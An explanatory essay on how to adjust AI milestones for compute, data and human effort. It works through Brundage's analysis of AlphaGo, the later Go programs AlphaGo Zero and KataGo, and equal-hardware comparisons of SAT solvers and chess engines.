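# Adjusting AI milestones for compute, data and human effort

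## Why a record score does not by itself show better algorithms

An AI milestone is a notable result by an AI system, such as a record score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or a win over a human champion. Milestones sometimes come from better methods, as people commonly assume, but a developer can also raise a score with more computing power, more or better training data, or more people working on the system. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to developers building larger versions of existing systems. Adjusting a milestone means estimating what the result would have been if one or more of these inputs had stayed at the level used for an earlier system.

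### The inputs to a score

The algorithm is a system's design and the procedure by which it learns and answers. Examples are the layout of a neural network, the rule that changes its parameters during training, and the search that picks a move in a board game. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Training compute is used to build the model, and more of it allows a larger model and more examples. Test-time compute is used when the finished model answers a question or chooses a move, and more of it allows the model to work through more intermediate steps first. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

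Training data are the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They can get more from the same number of tokens by improving the quality of the data, for example by filtering out duplicates and junk. Human effort includes both work on a particular system, such as tuning its settings or writing expert knowledge into it, and research that finds new algorithms.

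A simple formula puts these together:

P = f(a, C, D, E)

Here P is performance, a the algorithm, C compute, D training data and E the human work on the system itself. Research has no separate term because it affects the score through the algorithm it produces. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a shorter version, which assumes the developer has enough data and treats performance as a function of the compute budget alone. A better algorithm is then a function that gives higher performance for the same compute.

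A rise in P does not by itself show which of the four candidate causes are responsible. The causes also tend to change together. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so a developer who doubles the tokens for a model of a given size also doubles the compute.

Scores can also rise while an input falls. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still does better on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Using less compute was unusual, because OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Extra training compute therefore cannot explain GPT-5's better score, but the algorithm, the data, the human work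 or the compute spent on each answer still could.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, company B releases a language model two years after company A releases its own. Company B's model has a new network design and a higher score, and both models use the same amount of compute for each answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (out of 100) | 60 | 75 |
| Training compute | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
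| Training data | 300 billion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
| Work on the system | 10 person-years | 40 person-years |

B leads by 15 points, but it also had 100 times the compute, ten times the data and four times the labour. The formula splits the lead into two parts:

P(B) − P(A) = [f(a_B, C_B, D_B, E_B) − f(a_A, C_B, D_B, E_B)] + [f(a_A, C_B, D_B, E_B) − f(a_A, C_A, D_A, E_A)]

The left-hand bracket changes only the algorithm, with inputs held at B's level, and the right-hand bracket changes only the inputs, with A's algorithm held fixed. Both contain f(a_A, C_B, D_B, E_B), the score A's design would have reached with B's resources. Nobody built that system, so its score can only be an estimate, and the split between algorithm and inputs depends entirely on that estimate.

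Suppose A's design gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, with data and labour increasing in proportion. Three guesses at that number lead to three very different conclusions about the new design.

| Points A's design gains per tenfold compute | A's design with B's resources | Points left for the new design | Further compute A's design would need to reach 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
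| 7.5 | 75 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 70 | 5 | 10 times |
| 3 | 66 | 9 | 1,000 times |

The published scores and inputs are the same in every row, but the new design's contribution ranges from nothing in the top row to the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in compute in the bottom row. Even the points in the third column can be credited to the new design only if B's tokens were no better than A's, because a token count does not measure their quality.

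An analyst could instead compare the two designs at A's smaller budget, f(a_B, C_A, D_A, E_A) − f(a_A, C_A, D_A, E_A), and might get a different answer, because some designs show their advantage only at large scale. An estimate of the algorithm's contribution is therefore incomplete unless the analyst states the level of the other inputs.

### Two forms of adjustment

An adjustment is a counterfactual comparison between a real system and one that had, or would have had, equal inputs. Analysts express the result in one of two ways. They can hold the inputs fixed and compare scores, which gives the new design a 5-point advantage in the middle row of the table. Or they can fix the score and compare the inputs each method needs to reach it, which gives a factor of 10. Later work calls that factor the compute-equivalent gain.

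On a graph of score against compute, each algorithm has a rising curve, and a better algorithm's curve lies above and to the left of the old one. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain in score at fixed compute, and the horizontal distance is the reduction in compute at a fixed score. Pilz and colleagues draw the same graph with spending on compute as the horizontal axis. They call the upward shift a "performance effect", since a given budget now buys a better model, and the leftward shift an "access effect", since more organisations can now afford a given level of performance.

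The best-known historical measurement holds the score fixed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that set an image classification record in 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Epoch AI compares scores at fixed compute in an essay on software progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although the two models took the same amount of training compute. But this comparison controls only for compute, so the newer model may owe much of its lead to better data. Epoch AI argues in the same essay that better data account for much of what researchers usually report as algorithmic progress.

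The same evidence can be reported in both forms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on a common capability scale, defines algorithmic improvement as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It then restates the result at fixed compute, as a gain of about 0.3 units per year on that scale, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

The two forms can give different impressions of the same progress. When scores are near the maximum, a better method can hardly raise them, though it may still greatly reduce the compute needed. For example, Pilz and colleagues point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The choice of form also depends on the question. Estimating when small organisations will be able to train a model of a certain strength requires the inputs for a fixed score, while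 the score at fixed inputs is needed to estimate how strong a model a given budget will produce next year.

Money is a poor substitute for compute as a measure because training costs also fall when hardware gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, so it grew about fourfold over the period. The compute needed for that accuracy halved about every nine months, so it fell about fortyfold. Together, the two trends give a 160-fold drop in cost, reasonably close to the recorded one. Crediting the whole drop to algorithms would overstate their contribution several times over.

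All these comparisons are hard because historical records cover only the systems that somebody built. As Epoch AI observes, the records do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Researchers can run some of the missing experiments, but doing so at the largest scales is expensive. If they rely on past records instead, they will find it hard to separate the gains due to training compute from those due to algorithms, because both improved over the same years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this problem as common in such work.

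### Brundage's "states of the art"

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed that researchers speak of several "states of the art" in a field such as machine vision, each with an explicit statement of its inputs, quantified where possible. Researchers customarily use the term for the best result so far. Brundage argued that the best result on an average consumer's computer should be distinguished from the best result on the world's largest computer cluster, and that for some purposes the weaker result on the ordinary machine is more relevant. The availability of data and the amount of human fine-tuning matter in a similar way.

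In the invented example, system B holds the record for a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP. System A may still hold the record for 10²² FLOP, since B's release does not show that anyone can score above 60 with that amount. The usual way of talking about records leaves out A's result.

Brundage also asked how hardware and software progress affect each other, and described four links:

1. Faster hardware raises the level of performance that a given algorithm can reach. In deep learning, for instance, it allows larger networks and larger data sets.
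2. New software lets developers use more hardware at once. His examples were DistBelief and Gorila, two systems that spread the training of neural networks over many machines.
3. Better software and faster hardware can each let a system do the same task equally well in less time. Speed is thus a form of progress separate from the level of performance.
4. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, so that they find better algorithms sooner.

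When a system runs on many machines at once, it is hard to divide credit for the gain between algorithms and hardware. A thousand processors and an algorithm that spreads work over them are each of little use without the other.

If compute also helps researchers find better algorithms through experiments, then holding training compute equal removes only its direct effect. Some of the improvement still credited to algorithms would be due to the compute used in that research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. This is an estimate for one company in one year, but it suggests that the FLOP count of a finished model can leave out most of the compute used to develop it.

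Brundage offered no equation or estimates of his own, but he cited an analysis by Katja Grace of several domains in which algorithmic progress had contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware had. If those were the only two sources, algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the improvement. A few months later, he applied the proposal to DeepMind's Go program in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, arguing that nobody could infer significant progress in AlphaGo's methods from its victory "without first adjusting for hardware, data, and effort".

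### Why the cause of a trend matters to a forecast

A forecaster who extends a line of past scores assumes that whatever drove them will continue, but the inputs grow at different rates and run into different limits. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, while training sets grow 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency improves twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

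Compute is limited by chips, electricity and money, and data by the supply of high-quality material. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million each, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than it was. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and its *Data Insights* series puts the growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, training runs that grew fivefold a year would use an ever larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the construction of computing capacity as a whole would have to speed up for scaling to continue, at a time when capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

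In the invented example, the same two scores support different forecasts, depending on how much of B's lead came from extra inputs. Between A and B, compute grew tenfold a year and the score rose by 7.5 points a year. Suppose compute growth then slows to 2.5-fold a year, which is 0.4 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, with data and labour still growing in step with it. If extra inputs explain all of B's 15-point lead, the yearly gain drops to 3 points and the expected score two years later is 81. If they explain only 6 of the 15 points, as on the bottom row of the earlier table, they now add 1.2 points a year while new algorithms still add 4.5, and the expected score is about 86.

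The higher forecast assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old pace when compute growth slows. That may be wrong, because researchers would have less additional compute for experiments than before, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress in algorithms may itself result from compute growth, since a few methods help more at larger scale. If so, the 4.5 points a year would also shrink, and 86 would be too high.

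## The AlphaGo case, and what later Go programs showed

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Brundage wrote his essay that March, just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Several experts had described the win over Fan Hui as a major advance, and Brundage examined how much of it hardware, data and effort might each explain.

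*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose a move. The program explored possible continuations from the current position, and two neural networks limited this search. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the program could skip most of the others. A value network estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo also played some lines out quickly with a much simpler move-picker and averaged those results with the value network's estimates.

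### Hardware

Go programmers measure strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings have even odds, and a lead of 230 points, roughly one amateur rank in Go, gives a 79% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. They ran AlphaGo on machines of very different sizes, with ordinary processors (CPUs) for the search and graphics chips (GPUs) for the neural networks.

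| Program | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

Brundage observed that the smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. The largest version led Crazy Stone by 1,239 points. The one-GPU version, whose hardware was closest to Crazy Stone's, led by only 252, so on this comparison about 80% of the lead came from hardware.

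But the one-GPU version is a poor baseline. Adding a second GPU gained 557 points, more than the next 278 GPUs and 1,872 CPUs together, probably because both networks had been sharing a single GPU. The two-GPU version already led Crazy Stone by 809 points, and with that version as the baseline, hardware accounts for only about 35% of the final lead. Both percentages are rough, since Crazy Stone had five seconds a move and these AlphaGo versions had two. Brundage was right that hardware mattered a great deal, but the size of the adjustment depends heavily on whether the baseline has one GPU or two.

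He would have preferred to compare AlphaGo on equal hardware with darkfmcts3, a Facebook program that also used neural networks. Facebook's largest version had 64 GPUs but only 8 CPUs, and it was offline by the time he wrote. He also suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. But Crazy Stone used no GPUs, so its developer would have had to redesign it to use most of that cluster.

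Brundage also questioned how important the two networks were, because the cluster was so large. Silver and colleagues had tested this by removing parts of the program on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The full program scored 2,890. Without the value network it scored 2,416, and with neither network it scored 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. The networks therefore added over 1,400 points on the same machine. But the program used the GPUs only to run the networks, so this figure also includes the benefit of the GPUs. An analyst will credit most of AlphaGo's strength to whichever they remove, the hardware or the networks.

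These comparisons all concern test-time compute. The table covers the hardware AlphaGo played on, after DeepMind had trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about a month. Brundage's hardware adjustment therefore did not show how strong AlphaGo would have been with less training.

Brundage also used the hardware trend to forecast AlphaGo's strength against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo would have about five minutes a move in the match, compared with two seconds in DeepMind's hardware tests. Brundage extended the trend to five minutes a move and got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, which was consistent with his projection. The match didn't test the projection, however, because DeepMind had meanwhile enlarged the networks, trained them for longer and moved them to faster chips.

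### Data and effort

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games by highly ranked players on the KGS Go Server. Brundage thought these records might have contributed to AlphaGo's strength, but he offered no estimate because he had not yet checked what data rival programs used. DeepMind had said it would try to train AlphaGo by self-play alone, using only games the program played against itself, and Brundage thought the importance of the human games might remain unknown until then.

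The human games were inadequate for training one part of AlphaGo, the value network. When DeepMind trained it on them, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions. So even the 2015 program relied partly on data that DeepMind had generated with compute.

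Brundage counted 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. Some of the AlphaGo team, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were experts in computer Go. AlphaGo's search also used features the team had designed by hand, such as small patterns of stones. Brundage had argued in his earlier paper on modelling progress that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress when it required less human tuning.

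Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had argued that AlphaGo's methods were more general than those of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue depended on chess knowledge that experts had written into it. Brundage thought this contrast was too simple. AlphaGo learned from games, but its designers' knowledge of Go had guided their choice of networks and training stages. He would have seen less need for an adjustment if DeepMind had achieved the same result by simply applying DQN, its algorithm for Atari video games, to Go.

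Brundage concluded that the context of AlphaGo's victory should "at least slightly decrease our assessment of its size/suddenness/significance". He still called the victory impressive and took it as evidence that AlphaGo's kind of learning improves with more hardware and data. On suddenness, he pointed out that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Brundage added that breakthroughs would be less surprising if forecasters regularly published estimates for different levels of hardware, data and effort.

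He also said his assessment would rise if a program reached comparable strength through self-play alone, or if the same kind of networks achieved superhuman play in other games.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind reported the first of these later programs, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started from random play and used no human games. Before each move, it ran a search guided by its neural network, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

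In the first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

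| Version | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, compare the rated power of the chips each version of AlphaGo used in play. It fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They attribute the drop to better hardware at first and to better algorithms more recently.

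These results largely resolve Brundage's doubt about the hardware used during play. The later programs were far stronger on a single machine than AlphaGo Fan had been on its cluster. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan with 176 GPUs. The 2015 policy network was rated only 1,517. (Brundage had written that AlphaGo without search beat all existing programs, but 1,517 is below the ratings of Crazy Stone and Zen.) The exact rating gaps between versions call for some caution, because ratings based mainly on games between related programs tend to be too high, but this does not affect the match scores.

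DeepMind also measured how much the new network design had contributed. The team trained four networks on the same two million self-play games, with the same training objective, and let each play with five seconds a move. Two used the older design from AlphaGo Lee, and two used residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, making deeper networks easier to train. Within each pair, one kept the policy and value networks separate and the other combined them. Switching to residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

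This is much closer to an adjusted comparison than anything available to Brundage in 2016, because all four players had the same data and thinking time. Training compute still differed, because the residual networks had 39 layers in their main part, compared with 12 in the older ones, and so needed more calculation for each training example. Some of the 1,200 points may therefore be due to compute.

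### Compute in place of human games

AlphaGo Zero needed no human data, but generating its own data took a great deal of compute. Each move in self-play took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 200 moves, the 4.9 million games of the first run add up to about 12 years of continuous play by one copy of the program. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed around 1,500 copies playing at once. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports that 64 GPUs were used to update the network, but does not say how many chips generated the games.

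In the formula P = f(a, C, D, E), the human part of D fell to zero, and AlphaGo Zero used C to generate a much larger supply of games. An analyst who adjusted only for human data would have credited the whole gain to the algorithm, because the program won 100–0 without any human games. Adjusting only for the hardware used during play would have led to the same conclusion, since AlphaGo Zero ran on a twelfth as many TPUs as its opponent. Both adjustments leave out the compute used for self-play. Adjusting only for training compute would give the algorithm too little credit, because it would count the compute AlphaGo Zero used to generate its games but ignore the 160,000 human games that earlier versions learned from.

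A comparison by DeepMind shows roughly how much self-play the human games could replace. The team trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on the KGS games instead of self-play. This human-trained player was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. For that network, the KGS games therefore replaced at most a day of self-play, or about four years of play by a single copy if the pace was steady. A developer with much less compute would still have done better with the human games.

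Silver and colleagues conclude that learning without human examples takes "just a few more hours". That is true of elapsed time, but self-play used far more hardware during those hours than training on existing game records requires. The experiment settled Brundage's question about data by showing that the KGS games were not necessary for superhuman play, though it did not show that a program could do without them with the same amount of compute.

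AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It ended up 327 Elo points weaker. This suggests that human knowledge didn't help at the top level and may have hurt. But DeepMind did not publish Master's training compute in the paper, so longer training could also explain the gap.

### KataGo and the price of self-play

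Other groups soon found that self-play required a lot of compute. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of DeepMind's method, trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years. It was clearly superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo, which also began from random play without human games, surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total on the same type of chip. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF. Since KataGo was slightly stronger, the reduction in compute did not come from accepting weaker play.

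Wu checked the figure by estimating the computation each program used for self-play games. Running a neural network once takes computation roughly proportional to its number of blocks times the square of the number of channels in each block. He multiplied this by the number of times each program ran its network, and again found a factor of about 50. He called the measure crude, partly because he had to estimate ELF's total from the average length of its games.

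To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days. The factors below show how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each technique.

| Technique | Factor |
|---|---|
| Deep search on some moves and quick search on the rest | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration of unlikely moves, with the bad ones later removed from the training data | 1.25 |
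| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well as the next move | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Go-specific input features and shortcuts for ending games | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, leaving a factor of 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that longer runs would have shown larger effects, since several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when he stopped. He attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. The first four techniques, which he regards as general, account for a factor of about 3.6, and the two based on Go account for about 2.6.

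KataGo thus greatly reduced the compute needed for self-play, partly by reintroducing Go knowledge. An analyst who compared only the training compute of KataGo and ELF would count the whole fiftyfold reduction as progress in learning algorithms, although some of it came from human expertise of the kind Brundage wanted to adjust for. Even the general techniques may not reduce compute as much elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical precedent but cautions that the best way to divide compute between playing more games and searching positions more deeply may differ between Go and chess.

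### How Brundage's doubts held up

Brundage's revision was reasonable for the program that beat Fan Hui, which had learned from human games and owed a large part of its rating to a cluster that no rival had. Later programs could do without both, given enough self-play. His concern about hardware therefore remained valid, but it now applied to training rather than play, and he had made no adjustment for training. KataGo later greatly reduced the compute needed for training, but did not eliminate that requirement.

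The second result on his list came at the end of 2017, when *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied one generic algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. By Brundage's own standard, this should have raised his assessment of how general and scalable the methods were. AlphaGo Zero had already dropped the hand-made features, and its built-in knowledge of Go was little more than the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

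His doubt about effort has been only partly answered, because a program can contain less expert knowledge without needing fewer experts to design it. The 2016 AlphaGo paper has 20 authors and the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17. Ten names appear on both, including Silver's and Huang's, and the second also lists Fan Hui. KataGo's paper has a single author, Wu, but he started from methods that DeepMind, Facebook and others had published. Counting only his labour would leave out most of the research that made KataGo possible. The table of resources that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues later compiled for the AlphaGo family cannot fully solve that problem either.

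## Holding training compute equal

Most comparisons between Go programs left compute unequal because each developer used whatever machines were available. Researchers who want to measure progress apart from compute can equalise compute in three ways. One of them, running old and new programs on old and new machines, comes from work on logic solvers and chess engines. Most of those programs do not learn and so have no training compute, so experimenters equalise the compute used to run them. The same reasoning applies to training compute.

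### Three procedures

The most direct procedure is to run an older and a newer program on both an older and a newer machine, which gives four scores. The difference in score between the programs on the same machine is the effect of better software, and the difference between the machines with the same program is the effect of better hardware. Analysts then don't have to guess how the older program would score on the newer machine.

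Another procedure fixes a score s, usually one that a well-known older system reached. The researcher trains a newer system from scratch, tests it at intervals, and notes how much compute it has used when it first reaches s. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

The compute-equivalent gain starts from the newer system's score instead. It is the factor g by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match what the newer method achieves with compute C:

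f(a_old, g × C) = f(a_new, C)

If a new method reaches a given score with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the old method would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, the compute-equivalent gain is 3. The old method would also need a larger network and more data to make good use of the extra compute.

Training an old method on several times a modern budget is often too expensive. Researchers can instead extrapolate from smaller runs with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. In language models, error falls roughly as a power of compute. If the old method's error is L(C) = kC^(−α), multiplying its compute by g multiplies its error by g^(−α), so

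g = (L_old / L_new)^(1/α)

where L_old and L_new are the errors of the two methods with the same compute. Suppose the new method's error is 5% lower. With α = 0.05 the gain is 2.8, and with α = 0.04 it is 3.6. A small mistake in the fitted exponent therefore changes the answer considerably.

### Grace's survey of six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from logic solvers, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Where nobody had run old and new programs on the same machine, Grace subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. She estimated in this way that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, a range Brundage later cited.

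Subtracting hardware's contribution often gave only a rough estimate of software progress. The best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Grace attributed around half of that to hardware. But the chess researchers Levy and Newborn had estimated that each additional level of search was worth 200 points. On that estimate, deeper search on faster machines explained the whole rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989 and left nothing for software, which Grace thought implausible. The two contributions were also hard to separate on a Swedish rating list, where nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in a single jump at the end of 2008. The list's organisers had apparently introduced faster computers and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time.

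Competitions for SAT solvers gave Grace cleaner data. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. The 2007 and 2009 competitions used the same processors and shared many problems. Between those years, the best solving time on problems that came from industry or were written by hand fell by about 13% a year. It fell by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, when the organisers also moved to newer processors, though Grace doubted that the new machines explained the whole difference.

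She warned that many of her figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. One SAT researcher, João Marques-Silva, had published a set of problems chosen to illustrate the field's progress. The time needed to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of more than 16,000.

Work on mathematical optimisation shows how far such measurements can differ. Robert Bixby ran successive versions of commercial solvers on fixed hardware, using nearly 1,900 practical problems, and found that their speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years. At that rate, solvers would become more than 300,000 times faster in 20 years. Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby headed a company that sold one of the solvers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a later study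 by Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new solvers on old and new machines. Between 2001 and 2020, solvers for this class of problem became only about 50 times faster, and hardware about 20 times faster. The two studies cover different years and problems, but a forecaster who relied on Bixby's figure alone would have greatly overestimated the gains that Koch and colleagues found.

### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

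Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the full experiment on two machines, a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
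| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Each team of three solvers solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

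The table also shows that software's share of the improvement depends on the machine used to measure it. The old solvers averaged 53 problems on the old machine, and the new solvers averaged 191 on the new one, a gain of 138. Changing the software added 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one, so software accounts for either 30% or 80% of the gain. Much of the gain came from combining the new solvers with the new machine, and no experiment can assign that part to just one of them.

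Solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from better hardware. Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected its developers had tuned it closely to modern processors.

The choice of problems and solvers also affected the result. The team needed problems that old solvers had some chance of solving, and many recent competition problems were too large for the old computer. This probably excluded some cases where new software on new hardware has its greatest advantage. The team also had to repair the old solvers' source code before it would compile with modern compilers, and many solvers crashed or did worse when compiled for 64-bit systems. BerkMin, a successful early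 solver, could not be included because it survived only as a file that would not run on any recent version of Linux.

### Old and new chess engines

A chess engine is easier to slow down, because an experimenter can limit the number of positions it examines before each move. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) used this method to estimate how well the engine Stockfish 8 would have played on older computers. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 Elo, Kasparov's level, with the compute of a 100 MHz home computer from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern software reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

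Some of that software might be better on any machine, and some might be better only on large ones. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that could separate the two. He proposed two matches:

1. The old engine plays on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter finds the least compute with which the new engine can beat it.
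2. The new engine plays on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Comparing the compute each engine needs to reach the old level of play measures improvement on the task developers built the old engine for. Comparing them at the modern level also includes adaptation to bigger machines. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old compute to reach the old level, a gain of 100, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern compute to reach the modern level.

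Hippke ran the match at the modern level in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a family of engines that had won a world championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Hippke had expected about one draw in 2,200 games based on published ratings, so the match was too short to measure the size of the gap.

The 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish were close enough to compare. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. This is a compute-equivalent gain, although Hippke did not use the term. Over the same eight years, the best desktop processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish.

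With eight times the compute, the 2013 version of Stockfish gained 189 Elo points. That was half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a rating list covering many engines, but 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. Measuring both hardware and software progress in doublings of compute avoids the dispute over ratings. Hardware contributed three doublings and software five, so hardware's share was about 38%.

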